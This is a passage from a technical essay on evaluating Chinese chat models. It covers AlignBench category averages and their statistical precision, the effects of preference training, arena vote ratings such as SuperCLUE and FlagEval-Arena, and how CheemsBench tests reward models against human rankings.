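The reasoning and language averages can rank models differently, so they are not redundant. *COIG-P*, which used GPT-4o as the judge, compared Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The distilled model had the higher reasoning average, 5.43 against 4.88, but a much lower language average, 4.05 against 5.83. In writing, one of the language categories, it scored 4.25 against 6.23. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the better all-round assistant by overall score, 5.35 against 4.74, but that score doesn't show that it was weaker at reasoning.

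Tele-FLM-Chat, a 52-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom, is uneven in the other direction. With CritiqueLLM as the judge, it beat the June version of GPT-4 on the language average by 7.79 to 7.26, but lost overall by 6.20 to 6.83. Li and colleagues report these results as 107% of GPT-4's score on language and 91% overall.

The result is odder given how Li and colleagues trained the model. They started with a million instruction examples but got their best results from only 30,000, of which 25,000 were about mathematics, mostly at primary and middle school level. The model still scored only 4.21 in Mathematics, compared with 8.08 in Writing Ability and 8.53 on Open-ended Questions. They argue that the base model could already do routine language tasks and needed only a few examples to learn the format of a reply, while harder mathematics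 would need more data, perhaps with the intermediate steps marked. If so, the topics in a training set don't reliably predict which AlignBench categories will improve.

Using the overall score can also change which training data looks best. *TaP* generates training data from a list of 724 university subjects. With GPT-4o as the judge, Gemma-2-9B scored 4.64 overall after training on this data and 4.47 after training on Infinity-Instruct. On the language average, Infinity-Instruct was slightly ahead, by 5.21 to 5.17, so a developer of a writing assistant would have no reason to prefer TaP's data for that model.

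For Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage of TaP's data was much larger (6.45 against 5.28) and held in all eight categories. But nearly three quarters of the overall gain came from reasoning, where the average rose by 1.70 points, compared with 0.64 for language. Saying that the data improved "alignment" by 1.17 points would accurately describe the benchmark score, but most readers would probably not take that to mean mainly better reasoning.

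### What preference training changes

If some categories measure preference more directly than others, training a model on people's preferences should raise scores in those categories most. Hou and colleagues tested this with ChatGLM. In about 222,000 comparisons, annotators picked which of two answers they preferred. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used it to improve the chat model in two ways. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the chat model generates new answers during training, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on ready-made pairs of better and worse answers, which Hou and colleagues selected using the reward model.

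The table shows how much each method changed the AlignBench scores of a 32-billion-parameter and a 6-billion-parameter model, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Category | 32B, DPO | 32B, PPO | 6B, DPO | 6B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended Questions | +1.21 | +1.05 | +0.74 | +0.29 |
| Task-oriented Role Play | +0.79 | +0.58 | +0.32 | −0.18 |
| Writing Ability | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.41 |
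| Fundamental Language Ability | +0.34 | +0.53 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
| Advanced Chinese Understanding | −0.21 | +0.35 | −0.57 | −0.09 |
| Professional Knowledge | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.84 | +1.13 |
| Mathematics | +0.25 | −0.02 | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| Logical Reasoning | +0.18 | +0.60 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Overall | +0.31 | +0.38 | +0.22 | +0.32 |

The larger model mostly fits the expectation. It gained most in advice and opinions, improved in role play and writing, and fell slightly in Professional Knowledge. Hou and colleagues conclude that their reward model suits creative tasks and is less useful for advanced reasoning, because people's preferences depend more on style and format than on deep thinking. The PPO version doesn't fit this conclusion very well, since it gained 0.60 in Logical Reasoning, more than it gained in writing.

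The smaller model fits it even less. After PPO, it got slightly worse at role play and improved most in Professional Knowledge and Mathematics. It may have had more to gain in those two categories, since its Mathematics score started at just 2.71. Whatever the reason, a rise in a factual category can come from preference training.

Longer answers may account for some of the gains. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers grew by about a third after DPO and a quarter after PPO, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have scored creative writing higher for the extra length. They had tried to prevent this when training the reward model, by grouping pairs with similar length differences and balancing how often the longer answer was preferred. The smaller model's answers became slightly shorter after PPO, so length is unlikely to explain its improvement.

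Human judgments offer a partial check. Annotators compared the larger model before and after PPO on 400 other Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight areas. They preferred the PPO version in 30% of comparisons and the earlier one in 15%, and called the other 55% ties. The PPO version's margin was 32 percentage points in creative writing and 26 in role play, but only 4 in logic and 2 in mathematics. This supports the claim about style better than the AlignBench scores do. Annotators also favoured the PPO version by 22 points on knowledge questions, although its Professional Knowledge score on AlignBench had dropped. The two question sets differed, and annotators may have preferred clearer explanations that were no more accurate.

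*COIG-P* found that DPO on its Chinese preference pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning average by 0.20 but its language average by only 0.05. Writing and role play each gained about 0.3, but small losses in Fundamental Language Ability, Advanced Chinese Understanding and Professional Knowledge offset most of these gains. About a fifth of the pairs were on mathematics or logic, where the preferred answer is usually the correct one, so the training partly taught the model to answer correctly.

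*COIG-P* also reports results from training a 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of preference pair at a time. Surprisingly, training only on continuations of novels raised the model's Mathematics score from 4.65 to 5.74, while training only on mathematics pairs raised it to just 4.78. The novel continuations raised its Writing Ability score only from 5.65 to 5.79. The row for the full dataset in the same table repeats another model's scores, so the table may contain other mistakes.

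In *TaP*, preference training gave steadier results for language than for reasoning. The paper reports scores for five models before and after DPO. When DPO started from the versions trained on answers to GPT-4's questions, the language averages rose by 0.21 to 0.57, while the changes in reasoning ranged from −0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.62 for Gemma-2-9B.

Together, these experiments suggest that the language average is a somewhat better indicator of preference training than the overall score, though still an imperfect one. They do not support the assumption that preference training does not affect reasoning.

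### How precise a small subset can be

Removing questions makes a score noisier. A rough calculation of the noise can assume that a model's grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across questions, since the models of 2023 failed some questions completely and did well on others. The true figure will differ by model and category.

With 38 questions, the standard error of the average is 2.5 ÷ √38, or about 0.41. For an equal-weight average of several categories, the formula is

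standard error = (2.5 ÷ k) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ),

where k is the number of categories and each n is the number of questions in one of them. For the five categories that remain without reasoning and Professional Knowledge, this gives (2.5 ÷ 5) × √(1/68 + 1/58 + 1/38 + 1/75 + 1/116), or about 0.14. The small Open-ended Questions category contributes about a third of the total under the square root, because it counts as much as the others.

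The last column of the table below shows the largest gap to expect by chance between two equally good models in 19 cases out of 20, if their errors are unrelated.

| Categories kept | Questions | Standard error | Gap that chance could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, with AlignBench's own weights | 683 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Without the two reasoning categories | 479 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Also without Professional Knowledge | 355 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
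| Writing Ability, Task-oriented Role Play and Open-ended Questions | 229 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Open-ended Questions only | 38 | 0.41 | 1.12 |

GPT-4's overall lead of 1.29 over ChatGLM-turbo is far too large to be chance. On the 355-question subset, the two were level, with ChatGLM-turbo ahead by only 0.02. ChatGLM-turbo's largest lead, 0.74 on Open-ended Questions, is within the margin of error. These results suggest that ChatGLM-turbo did about as well as GPT-4 outside reasoning and professional knowledge, but not that it did better.

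GPT-3.5-turbo leads ChatGLM-pro by 0.25 overall, while ChatGLM-pro leads by 0.19 on the language average. Both differences are also within the margin, so the apparent reversal could be due to chance.

These margins are probably too wide, because models tend to score poorly on the same questions, so part of the error cancels out when a tester compares two of them. If their grades have a correlation of 0.5, the margins shrink by about 30%. GPT-3.5-turbo's overall lead would then just pass the threshold of 0.21, but ChatGLM-pro's lead on language would still fall short of 0.24. A tester who has the grade for each question can avoid assuming a correlation by subtracting one model's grade from the other's on each question and measuring the spread of the differences.

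More questions would solve much of the problem. Open-ended Questions would need a little over 300 items, about eight times as many as now, to be as precise as the five-category average. But adding questions would not correct any consistent bias in the judge. If GPT-4 gives every long letter an extra half point, the average score for a thousand long letters will still be half a point too high.

### Choosing the subset before seeing the scores

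A tester who chooses the subset after looking at the results can often get the answer they want. Eight categories can form 255 subsets. With the categories weighted equally, ChatGLM-turbo beats the June version of GPT-4 in 23 of them. None of the 23 includes Mathematics or Logical Reasoning, but many would be easy to justify afterwards. For example, a subset of advice, role play and Chinese understanding sounds like a sensible test of a Chinese companion app.

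Even an honest team that looks through the categories for its model's strengths will almost always find one, and will usually be able to think of a reason for it. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an independent 50% chance of leading in each of the eight categories. The chance that a particular model leads in at least one is 1 − (½)⁸, or 99.6%.

The choice of subset can also change which training method scores higher. In Hou and colleagues' results for the larger model, PPO beats DPO overall by 6.75 to 6.68, but DPO beats PPO by 8.16 to 8.02 on the average of writing, role play and open-ended questions. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. Hou and colleagues say that PPO has a slight edge but takes far more computing resources, so the choice of subset could affect what a developer spends.

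The remedy is to write down in advance which categories count, how much each one weighs, which judge and benchmark version to use, and how big a difference would matter. The tester can still look at other subsets afterwards, as long as the report presents those results as ideas to check with new questions or new models.

For models with published scores, it's too late to choose a measure in advance. The language average is then the safest choice because Liu and colleagues defined it in 2023, before anyone had trained today's models. The 355-question subset may fit the idea of general alignment better, but a paper that introduces it should also report the overall score and all eight category scores.

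### Letting preferences choose the questions

All these subsets depend on someone's opinion about which categories reflect preference. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to learn this from data instead. Their method, BenchAlign, keeps existing benchmark questions but weights each question so that the weighted total ranks models in the order people prefer them.

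It starts with a set of models whose preference ranking is already known. Each model's total is the sum of its question scores multiplied by the weights. For every pair in which model i ranks above model j, the training adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two totals. If the preferred model has a total of 2 and the other has 1, the penalty is about 0.31. With the totals reversed, it is about 1.31. The method adjusts the weights until the sum of the penalties is as low as possible, then tests them on models it has not seen. This is the same idea as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, applied to whole models rather than single answers.

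The main experiments used 4,364 models and about 21,000 English questions from a public leaderboard, including difficult exam questions and competition mathematics. In one test, Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and used them to rank larger models by helpfulness. The reweighted questions put 76.5% of pairs in the preferred order, compared with 60.5% for the unweighted benchmarks.

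They also tried using only the one task out of 52 that best matched the preferences, which is the closest equivalent to choosing an AlignBench category. This subset got 67.8% of pairs right, which was better than weighting everything equally but worse than weighting individual questions.

The preferences in these experiments came from reward models, not directly from people. The reward models scored each model's answers to a separate set of prompts, and these scores produced the ranking that BenchAlign had to match. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the accuracy on the same large models was only 63.7%, against 47.7% for the unweighted benchmarks. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, BenchAlign will favour questions that long-winded models happen to do well on. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not capture the full range of human preferences.

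The method also needs a lot of data. Gutierrez and colleagues estimate that it requires about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions when nobody knows in advance which ones are informative. Using other methods to select the most informative questions beforehand cut the number of questions to 1,500 with almost no loss of accuracy. In some cases as few as 20 models were enough, but the researchers found these groups only by trying many and keeping the best. They found no reliable way to identify such a group in advance.

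AlignBench is much too small to fit a separate weight for each question, because that would mean adjusting 683 weights to match the 17 models in the first ranking. Some set of weights could reproduce almost any order of those models, including a random one, but would probably misplace an eighteenth model. Fitting one weight for each of the eight categories would be less extreme, but 17 models is still very few, especially when their category scores tend to rise and fall together.

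Learned weights are also harder to interpret. A reader can understand and argue about a decision to leave out mathematics, but it is much less clear what it means for question 212 to count three times as much as question 213. The formula allows negative weights, so a model could in principle lose credit for a correct answer because the models people liked tended to get that question wrong.

A clear advantage of fitting over choosing categories by judgment is that it includes a test. Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights on one group of models and checked them on another. Anyone who proposes a subset of AlignBench could do the same, but they would need human preferences for enough models to make the check meaningful. The human ratings that Liu and colleagues collected cover only eight models.

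## Checking benchmarks against the votes of Chinese users

Public voting sites like Chatbot Arena, known as arenas, collect human preferences for many more models. A user types a question, votes for one of two anonymous answers or calls a tie, and only then learns which models produced them. Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By September 2025 it had over 3.5 million votes on more than 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

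Votes like these check a benchmark more independently than AlignBench's own annotators could, because the voters ask their own questions and judge the responses without a reference answer.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate depends partly on which opponents a model happened to meet. Arenas therefore usually turn votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

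P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, on a scale where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives Arena's overall ratings for 16–22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, and the highest-placed Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488. If a tie counts as half a win, this 39-point gap means the top model should beat the 22nd only about 56% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400))).

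The ratings are also uncertain. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × 2 × (400 / ln 10) / √n ≈ 680 / √n.

Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes, so its margin of error should be about 10 points, as Arena reports. The models in seventh to tenth place were only 2 points apart, so their order is not statistically meaningful.

Some arenas use the older Elo method from chess, which updates the ratings after every vote. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the winner's expected chance of winning and K is a fixed step size. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. If two models start at 1500, K is 32, and model A wins the first vote and loses the second, A ends on 1498.5 and B on 1501.5, although each won once. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together and would rate them equally. Chatbot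 Arena switched to it for this reason, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains.

*Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) describes a small Chinese arena where visitors compared stored answers to 360 fixed instructions. Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B ranked third of ten models by win rate but ninth by Elo rating. It may have met weaker opponents than the others did, and the order of the votes could also have contributed.

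### SuperCLUE's three sets of data

SuperCLUE was an early attempt to find out whether automatic tests predict how Chinese users vote. Xu and colleagues built three datasets for it.

The first, CArena, contains about 9,900 votes cast since 15 May 2023 on the LangYa Leaderboard, an arena for Chinese speakers. Xu and colleagues found that most questions fell into ten groups, including small talk, role play, code, calculation and safety. They scored each model by the share of battles it won or tied, rather than by a rating.

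The OPEN set has 600 questions. Each of the ten groups has 30, and each of those has a follow-up that tests whether the model can continue the conversation. GPT-4 compares each answer with ChatGPT's, and the score is again the share of the model's answers that win or tie.

The CLOSE set turns the 300 opening questions into multiple choice. GPT-3.5 wrote the four options for each question, and people checked them in three rounds. For example, one original question requires the model to suggest ways to stop a friend from copying exaggerated weight-loss methods found online, while the multiple-choice version only requires it to pick the best of four responses. A model could recognise the sensible option without being able to write advice that would persuade the friend.

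| Model | CLOSE (%) | OPEN, first question (%) | OPEN, follow-up (%) | User votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.7 | 94.5 | 94.9 | – |
| Claude Instant | 64.3 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 86.0 |
| MiniMax | 60.7 | 65.3 | 47.3 | 86.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 85.6 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.2 | 51.2 | 30.1 | 82.8 |
| ERNIE Bot | 56.7 | 57.1 | 41.7 | – |
| Ziya-13B | 56.7 | 29.1 | 14.1 | 72.5 |
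| 360 Brain | 56.4 | 28.9 | 18.4 | – |
| SparkDesk | 55.7 | 59.5 | 32.6 | – |
| MOSS | 41.0 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 69.0 |
| RWKV-World-7B | 19.7 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 80.2 |

GPT-4 and Claude Instant did as well on the follow-ups as on the opening questions, while SparkDesk fell from 59.5% to 32.6%. A single-turn benchmark like AlignBench can't detect this weakness.

The vote percentages are high because a tie counts as a success for both models. If the seven models with votes mostly faced each other, more than half of the battles must have ended in ties. GPT-4 rated its own answers very highly, but CArena has no votes on GPT-4, so it can't be used to check whether Chinese users agreed.

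To test GPT-4 as a judge, Xu and colleagues had people judge some of the same comparisons against ChatGPT. The average win rates from GPT-4 and the human raters had a correlation of 0.80. The paper calls this "a high agreement of 80%", but it is a system-level correlation, not the share of comparisons on which GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same verdict. Liu and colleagues later reported a much higher correlation, 0.998, for AlignBench. The models and questions differed, so the two figures don't show which judging method was better.

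### Does multiple choice miss what people prefer?

Xu and colleagues claim that accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not capture preference on open-ended ones. Across the eight Chinese models they tested, the correlation between CLOSE and the opening questions of OPEN was 0.55, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). But with only eight models, a real relationship could easily fail to reach significance. Across all eleven models in the table, the correlation is 0.77, which is significant.

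The spread of the scores is better evidence. Seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55.7% and 60.7% on CLOSE. With 300 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so these seven models could have been equally good. On the open-ended versions of the same questions, they scored between 28.9% and 65.3%. GPT-4's scores for free answers therefore separated the models much more, but users might not have made the same distinctions.

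The other claim is that open-ended and multiple-choice scores together predict users' votes. Xu and colleagues calculated how well several combinations of scores correlate with CArena. The highest correlation, 0.94, came from giving CLOSE a weight of 0.49 and the follow-up questions 0.51. Their figures match a calculation with only five models (MiniMax, the two ChatGLM models, Ziya and MOSS), which leaves out Claude Instant and RWKV-World-7B, although both also have votes.

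RWKV-World-7B came last on every test, yet it won or tied 80.2% of the battles that users judged. In the breakdown by type of question, its win-or-tie rate was never above 65% and averaged about 43%. The breakdown may cover only part of the votes, but the other models' overall figures fit their breakdowns, so the 80.2% could well be a mistake. The table below shows how much the comparison depends on this figure.

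| Score used to predict the votes | Five models, as published | All seven models | All seven, with RWKV at 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| OPEN, first question | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| OPEN, follow-up | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| CLOSE and follow-up combined | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

With all seven models and the published votes, adding multiple choice makes the prediction worse. With the lower figure for RWKV-World-7B, multiple choice alone predicts the votes best, which is nearly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues concluded. The combined score was likely to perform well on the original five models because the researchers chose its weights to fit those models.

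So neither claim about predicting votes is secure. The 9,900 votes make each model's win rate fairly precise, but five or seven models are far too few for a reliable correlation.

### Later Chinese arenas

The best-documented later arena for Chinese users is FlagEval-Arena, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In *FlagEval-Arena*, Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report that the platform had collected tens of thousands of valid votes since its launch in late September 2024. They thought Arena's voters came mostly from the technical community, so they advertised their own platform on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Another Chinese arena, CompassArena, supplied the Chinese votes in JudgerBench.

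FlagEval-Arena lets voters say whether an answer is "better" or "much better". When the ranking is computed, a "better" vote counts as 0.75 of a win and a "much better" vote as 1. Ties made up 15% of the votes, compared with 36% in a sample from Arena. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra options, although the two sites also had different users and models. The ranking hardly changed when they ignored the strength of preference, so the main benefit of the extra options was probably fewer ties.

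By March 2025, the best models on the site were hard to tell apart. Most could give correct or useful answers to users' everyday questions. The ranking differed from those of more technical arenas. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models did not reach the top group, and the same was true in Arena's own ranking for Chinese conversations.

Rankings for a single language are based on far fewer votes than an overall ranking. On 21 December 2025, the French ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 52,096 votes spread over 178 models. The leading model, from Baidu, had only 179 votes and a margin of ±47 points, so its true position could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. A Chinese ranking may have more votes, but if its margins are also wide, its leader may not be the best model in Chinese.

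### The missing check on AlignBench

No published study seems to have correlated AlignBench scores with the votes of Chinese users. The closest is *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), which compared 30 models' results on other tests in Chinese with their Chatbot Arena rankings at the end of 2024. It used Spearman's coefficient, which measures how similar two rankings are.

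| Test in Chinese | What it asks for | Correlation with the arena ranking |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Answers to mathematics problems | 0.86 |
| ARC | Answers to science questions | 0.82 |
| CMMLU | Answers to original Chinese exam questions | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 0.55 |
| Global-MMLU | Answers to English exam questions, translated by people | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Answers to English exam questions, translated by machine | 0.47 |
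| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 |
| XQuAD | Answers found in a passage | 0.11 |

*The Bitter Lesson* concludes that tests written in the local language are crucial, because CMMLU matched the votes better than either translation of MMLU. That is plausible, but with 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.68 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85, and two other translated tests matched the votes better than CMMLU. It is also unclear from the study's description whether the arena ranking came only from Chinese conversations.

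It seems odd that mathematics predicts votes best, since few people ask an assistant for mathematics. One explanation is that the 30 models varied a lot in quality, and better models tend to be better at everything. A difficult mathematics test may separate them more clearly than the other benchmarks do.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) supports this with evidence from more similar models. It compared three strong models, each with and without extended reasoning, in seven languages including Chinese. Arena ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with scores on a translated mathematics competition and −0.26 with scores on INCLUDE, a set of regional exam questions. Extended reasoning greatly improved the test scores but often did not improve the arena ratings.

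The paper's own test did much better, with a correlation of 0.94. In this test, a model translates an English text into other languages and back, and the score measures how much of the meaning survives. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The match is impressive, but the six models are three pairs of closely related models, so it is weaker evidence than a match across six unrelated ones.

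AlignBench might match the votes better than a mathematics test does for models like these. Extended reasoning barely changed Qwen3's AlignBench score, and it often made little difference to the votes too. In English, across nine models in *Auto-Arena* (2024), the correlation with votes was 0.83 for MT-Bench, which also uses open-ended questions, and 0.56 for MMLU. But nobody has shown that AlignBench has the same advantage with Chinese users.

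*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) did such a check for Basque, a language with far fewer speakers. It found correlations above 0.80 between average scores on Basque tests and Basque users' votes. Tests originally written in Basque matched the votes particularly well.

A high AlignBench score is reasonable evidence that a model answers well by the standard of the benchmark's annotators. Without a similar study, we don't know how well the score predicts the choices of ordinary Chinese users.

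The study would be fairly easy to do. Researchers would need to run AlignBench on models that already have enough Chinese votes, using the same judge and the same version of the questions for every model. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 downloadable conversations from April to July 2025, and the Chinese ones would be a starting point. The number of models matters most, because a correlation of 0.8 from 10 models could plausibly reflect a true value as low as 0.34, while with 30 models the lower limit would be about 0.62.

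### Who votes and what they ask

Votes are also an imperfect standard. Arena users are volunteers, and many come out of curiosity about AI. FlagEval-Arena's advertising should have brought in a broader group, but people who can't easily use a website or app are still missing. The platform's traffic also fell at times as people settled on a favourite assistant and had less reason to compare two.

Users' questions are very different from AlignBench's. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues labelled about 2,000 prompts by hand. About 68% were requests for information, such as how to do something, and 13% were for writing. Mathematics and reasoning puzzles together made up 3.6%, yet those two categories account for half of AlignBench's overall score. Some prompts may have come from the ready-made examples that the site offers beginners.

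*The Bitter Lesson* found a different mix of requests in conversations from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, another collection of chats. Writing was the largest category in all six languages it studied, including Chinese, at 30–45%, and mathematics made up 3–7%. Mathematics is a small share of requests in both sets of figures, but the categories and users differed, so neither set describes Chinese users in general.

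Voters also respond to things that benchmarks usually ignore, such as speed. When FlagEval-Arena first included models that reason at length, its users strongly preferred models that answered quickly, so the team moved the slow models to a separate mode for users willing to wait. AlignBench scores only the finished text, so a model loses no points for taking a minute to write a wedding message.

Most votes come after a single exchange, before the user has put the answer to use. A user may vote for the warmer of two wedding messages to a cousin, and only later learn that the cousin found it insincere.

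### Correcting for length, layout and position

Voters may favour an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. Arenas correct for this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …)).

Here r_A and r_B are the models' strengths, each d is a difference in style between the two answers, and each β is the effect of that difference, estimated from all the votes. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's answers are longer and the estimated effect of the extra length is 0.2. The votes would then split 55 to 45 in A's favour. The corrected fit attributes this lead to length and gives both models the same rating.

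FlagEval-Arena corrects for four such differences: length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. After the correction, the text models' ratings were even closer together, and some models that wrote long or heavily formatted answers fell from the top ranks.

Zheng, Xuan and colleagues warn against concluding that style caused the votes. In a sample they read, models with better formatting usually gave fuller and more considerate answers too. If so, the correction takes away some credit those models deserved. It also can't remove subtler effects, such as flattery, unless someone can measure them.

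An answer's position can be handled in the same way. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a new source of votes, ordinary chats with one model that the site sometimes turns into a battle between two. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left. Models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies also had an advantage. Since May 2026, Arena has included a term for each bias in its fit.

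Developers can also take advantage of luck. A company that enters many versions of a model and publicises only the highest-rated one will tend to get an inflated rating, even if all the versions are equally good. FlagEval-Arena strictly limits how many systems one organisation can enter.

Factual errors are harder to correct for, because the fit can only adjust for things that someone has measured. People who ask for information often don't know the answer and may not look it up before voting. The false detail about the 1896 Olympics that AlignBench's judge praised could easily have won votes too. A benchmark with carefully checked reference answers can catch such errors better than an arena can, as long as the reference covers the fact.

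## Testing reward models on answers ranked by people

AlignBench and the voting sites grade the answers an assistant writes. To test a reward model, researchers collect the answers in advance, have people rank them, and check whether the reward model puts them in the same order. They could instead train an assistant with each reward model and compare the assistants, but this is expensive, and the results also depend on the training method.

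A reward model that seems fine on a leaderboard can still be a poor guide for training, because training can magnify its mistakes. If the model badly overrates one answer in 20, the mistake will seldom come up in a comparison of two random answers. But when the model has to pick the best of 32 answers, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, and the model may well pick that answer.

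### How CheemsBench collects its rankings

Wen and colleagues built CheemsBench from 1,146 questions in open datasets, including some from AlignBench, and 1,346 instructions from real users. Each prompt has five answers, drawn from a pool of 12 models ranging from a 1.8-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models, especially the Llama ones, slipped into other languages or produced gibberish. Annotators threw out answers with long meaningless passages but kept those with a little language mixing, so the benchmark also tests how reward models handle such mixing.

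People then compared the answers three at a time. Different annotators, working independently, made five of these comparisons for each question. If the answers A to E are arranged in a circle, each comparison covers three neighbours, giving the groups ABC, BCD, CDE, DEA and EAB. Together the groups cover all ten possible pairs, and adjacent answers such as A and B are compared twice.

The team had 29 professional annotators, who each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. At that rate, the 12,460 comparisons would take them about 11 working days, not counting any checking. That is little effort compared with training a large model, but much slower than using GPT-4o to make the comparisons.

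The annotators followed written guidelines on harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. They scored each answer from 0 to 5 and then compared those with equal scores. The harmlessness rules cover discrimination, privacy and illegal activity, and require answers to adhere to "core socialist values". When annotators disagreed during quality checks, they had to decide by the guidelines rather than by personal judgement. The rankings therefore reflect what trained annotators prefer under one set of rules, which may differ from what users would choose.

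### Judgements that go round in a circle

Five people can each rank answers sensibly and still contradict one another. The invented example below uses five answers to one question.

| Answers compared | Annotator's order, best first |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A, C |
| B, C, D | B, C, D |
| C, D, E | C, E, D |
| D, E, A | E, A, D |
| E, A, B | B, E, A |

Everyone who saw B put it first, and everyone who saw D put it last. But A beat C, C beat E, and E beat A, so no ranking of these three can match all the annotators' preferences.

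Wen and colleagues treat the judgements as a graph, in which each answer is a point and an arrow runs from the better answer to the worse one. If an annotator calls two answers equal, arrows run both ways. An algorithm searches for a cycle, a route along the arrows that leads back to its starting point. It merges the answers on that route into one group, on the assumption that they are about equally good, and repeats until no cycles remain.

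The algorithm then sorts what is left. It gives the top rank to any answer with no arrow pointing at it, removes that answer from the graph, and repeats for the next rank. In the example, B comes first, then A, C and E together, then D. This is a partial ranking because it doesn't order the three answers in the middle. Seven of the ten original pairs still have a winner, since B beats each of the other four answers and A, C and E each beat D.

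The real data look similar. CheemsBench has 17,600 pairs with a winner, an average of about seven per question.

Merging is a cautious way to treat disagreement, but it can lose a lot of information. If the annotator who compared B, C and D had put D first by mistake, the arrows would form a cycle through all five answers, and the question would have no usable pairs left. The algorithm can't distinguish a slip like this from a real difference in taste.

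Wen and colleagues also measured how often the original judgements conflicted with the final rankings. The rates for people were 20% on the open-dataset questions and 22% on the real instructions, compared with 26% and 32% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was less consistent than a group of people, though people might be expected to vary more.

### Accuracy and exact match

CheemsBench scores a reward model in two ways. Accuracy is its pairwise agreement with the human ranking:

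accuracy = (1/N) × Σ I(r_w > r_l),

where N is the number of pairs, r_w and r_l are the scores it gives to the preferred and the other answer, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Exact match is the share of questions on which it gets every pair right:

exact match = (1/M) × Σ I(r_w > r_l for every pair in the question),

where M is the number of questions.

Suppose a reward model scores B at 2.1, C at 1.4, D at 1.0, A at 0.9 and E at 0.3. It wrongly puts D above A and E, so it gets five of the seven pairs right. Its accuracy on this question is 71%, but its exact match is zero. The order of A, C and E doesn't matter. Random guessing would get half the pairs right on average, but all seven right only 5% of the time, because 6 of the 120 possible orders put B first and D last.

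Exact match is more relevant to training, since a single badly overrated answer can do damage. The paper averages accuracy and exact match across categories for each half of the benchmark, then averages the four resulting numbers to get an overall score. An overall score of about 50% is therefore much better than guessing.

### How reward models did

The table compares several models' results with their accuracy on RewardBench, the standard English test for reward models.

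| Model | RewardBench | Open datasets: accuracy | Exact match | Real instructions: accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheemsRM | 91.9% | 85.7% | 50.8% | 83.2% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 75.4% | 32.9% | 74.8% | 31.1% |
| CompassJudger-1 14B | 84.1% | 74.5% | 32.7% | 69.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | – | 73.4% | 30.6% | 67.8% | 22.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1% | 72.1% | 28.3% | 70.1% | 23.7% |
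| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.4% | 72.1% | 28.5% | 70.0% | 25.9% |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, was the best of the existing models, but it ordered all the answers correctly on fewer than a third of the questions. Most models did worse on the real instructions. Wen and colleagues think this is because these instructions are less like the public data that reward models train on. People's judgements also conflicted slightly more often on the real instructions, so the answers may be harder to judge. Models generally did best on reasoning questions, where the answers are more clear-cut.

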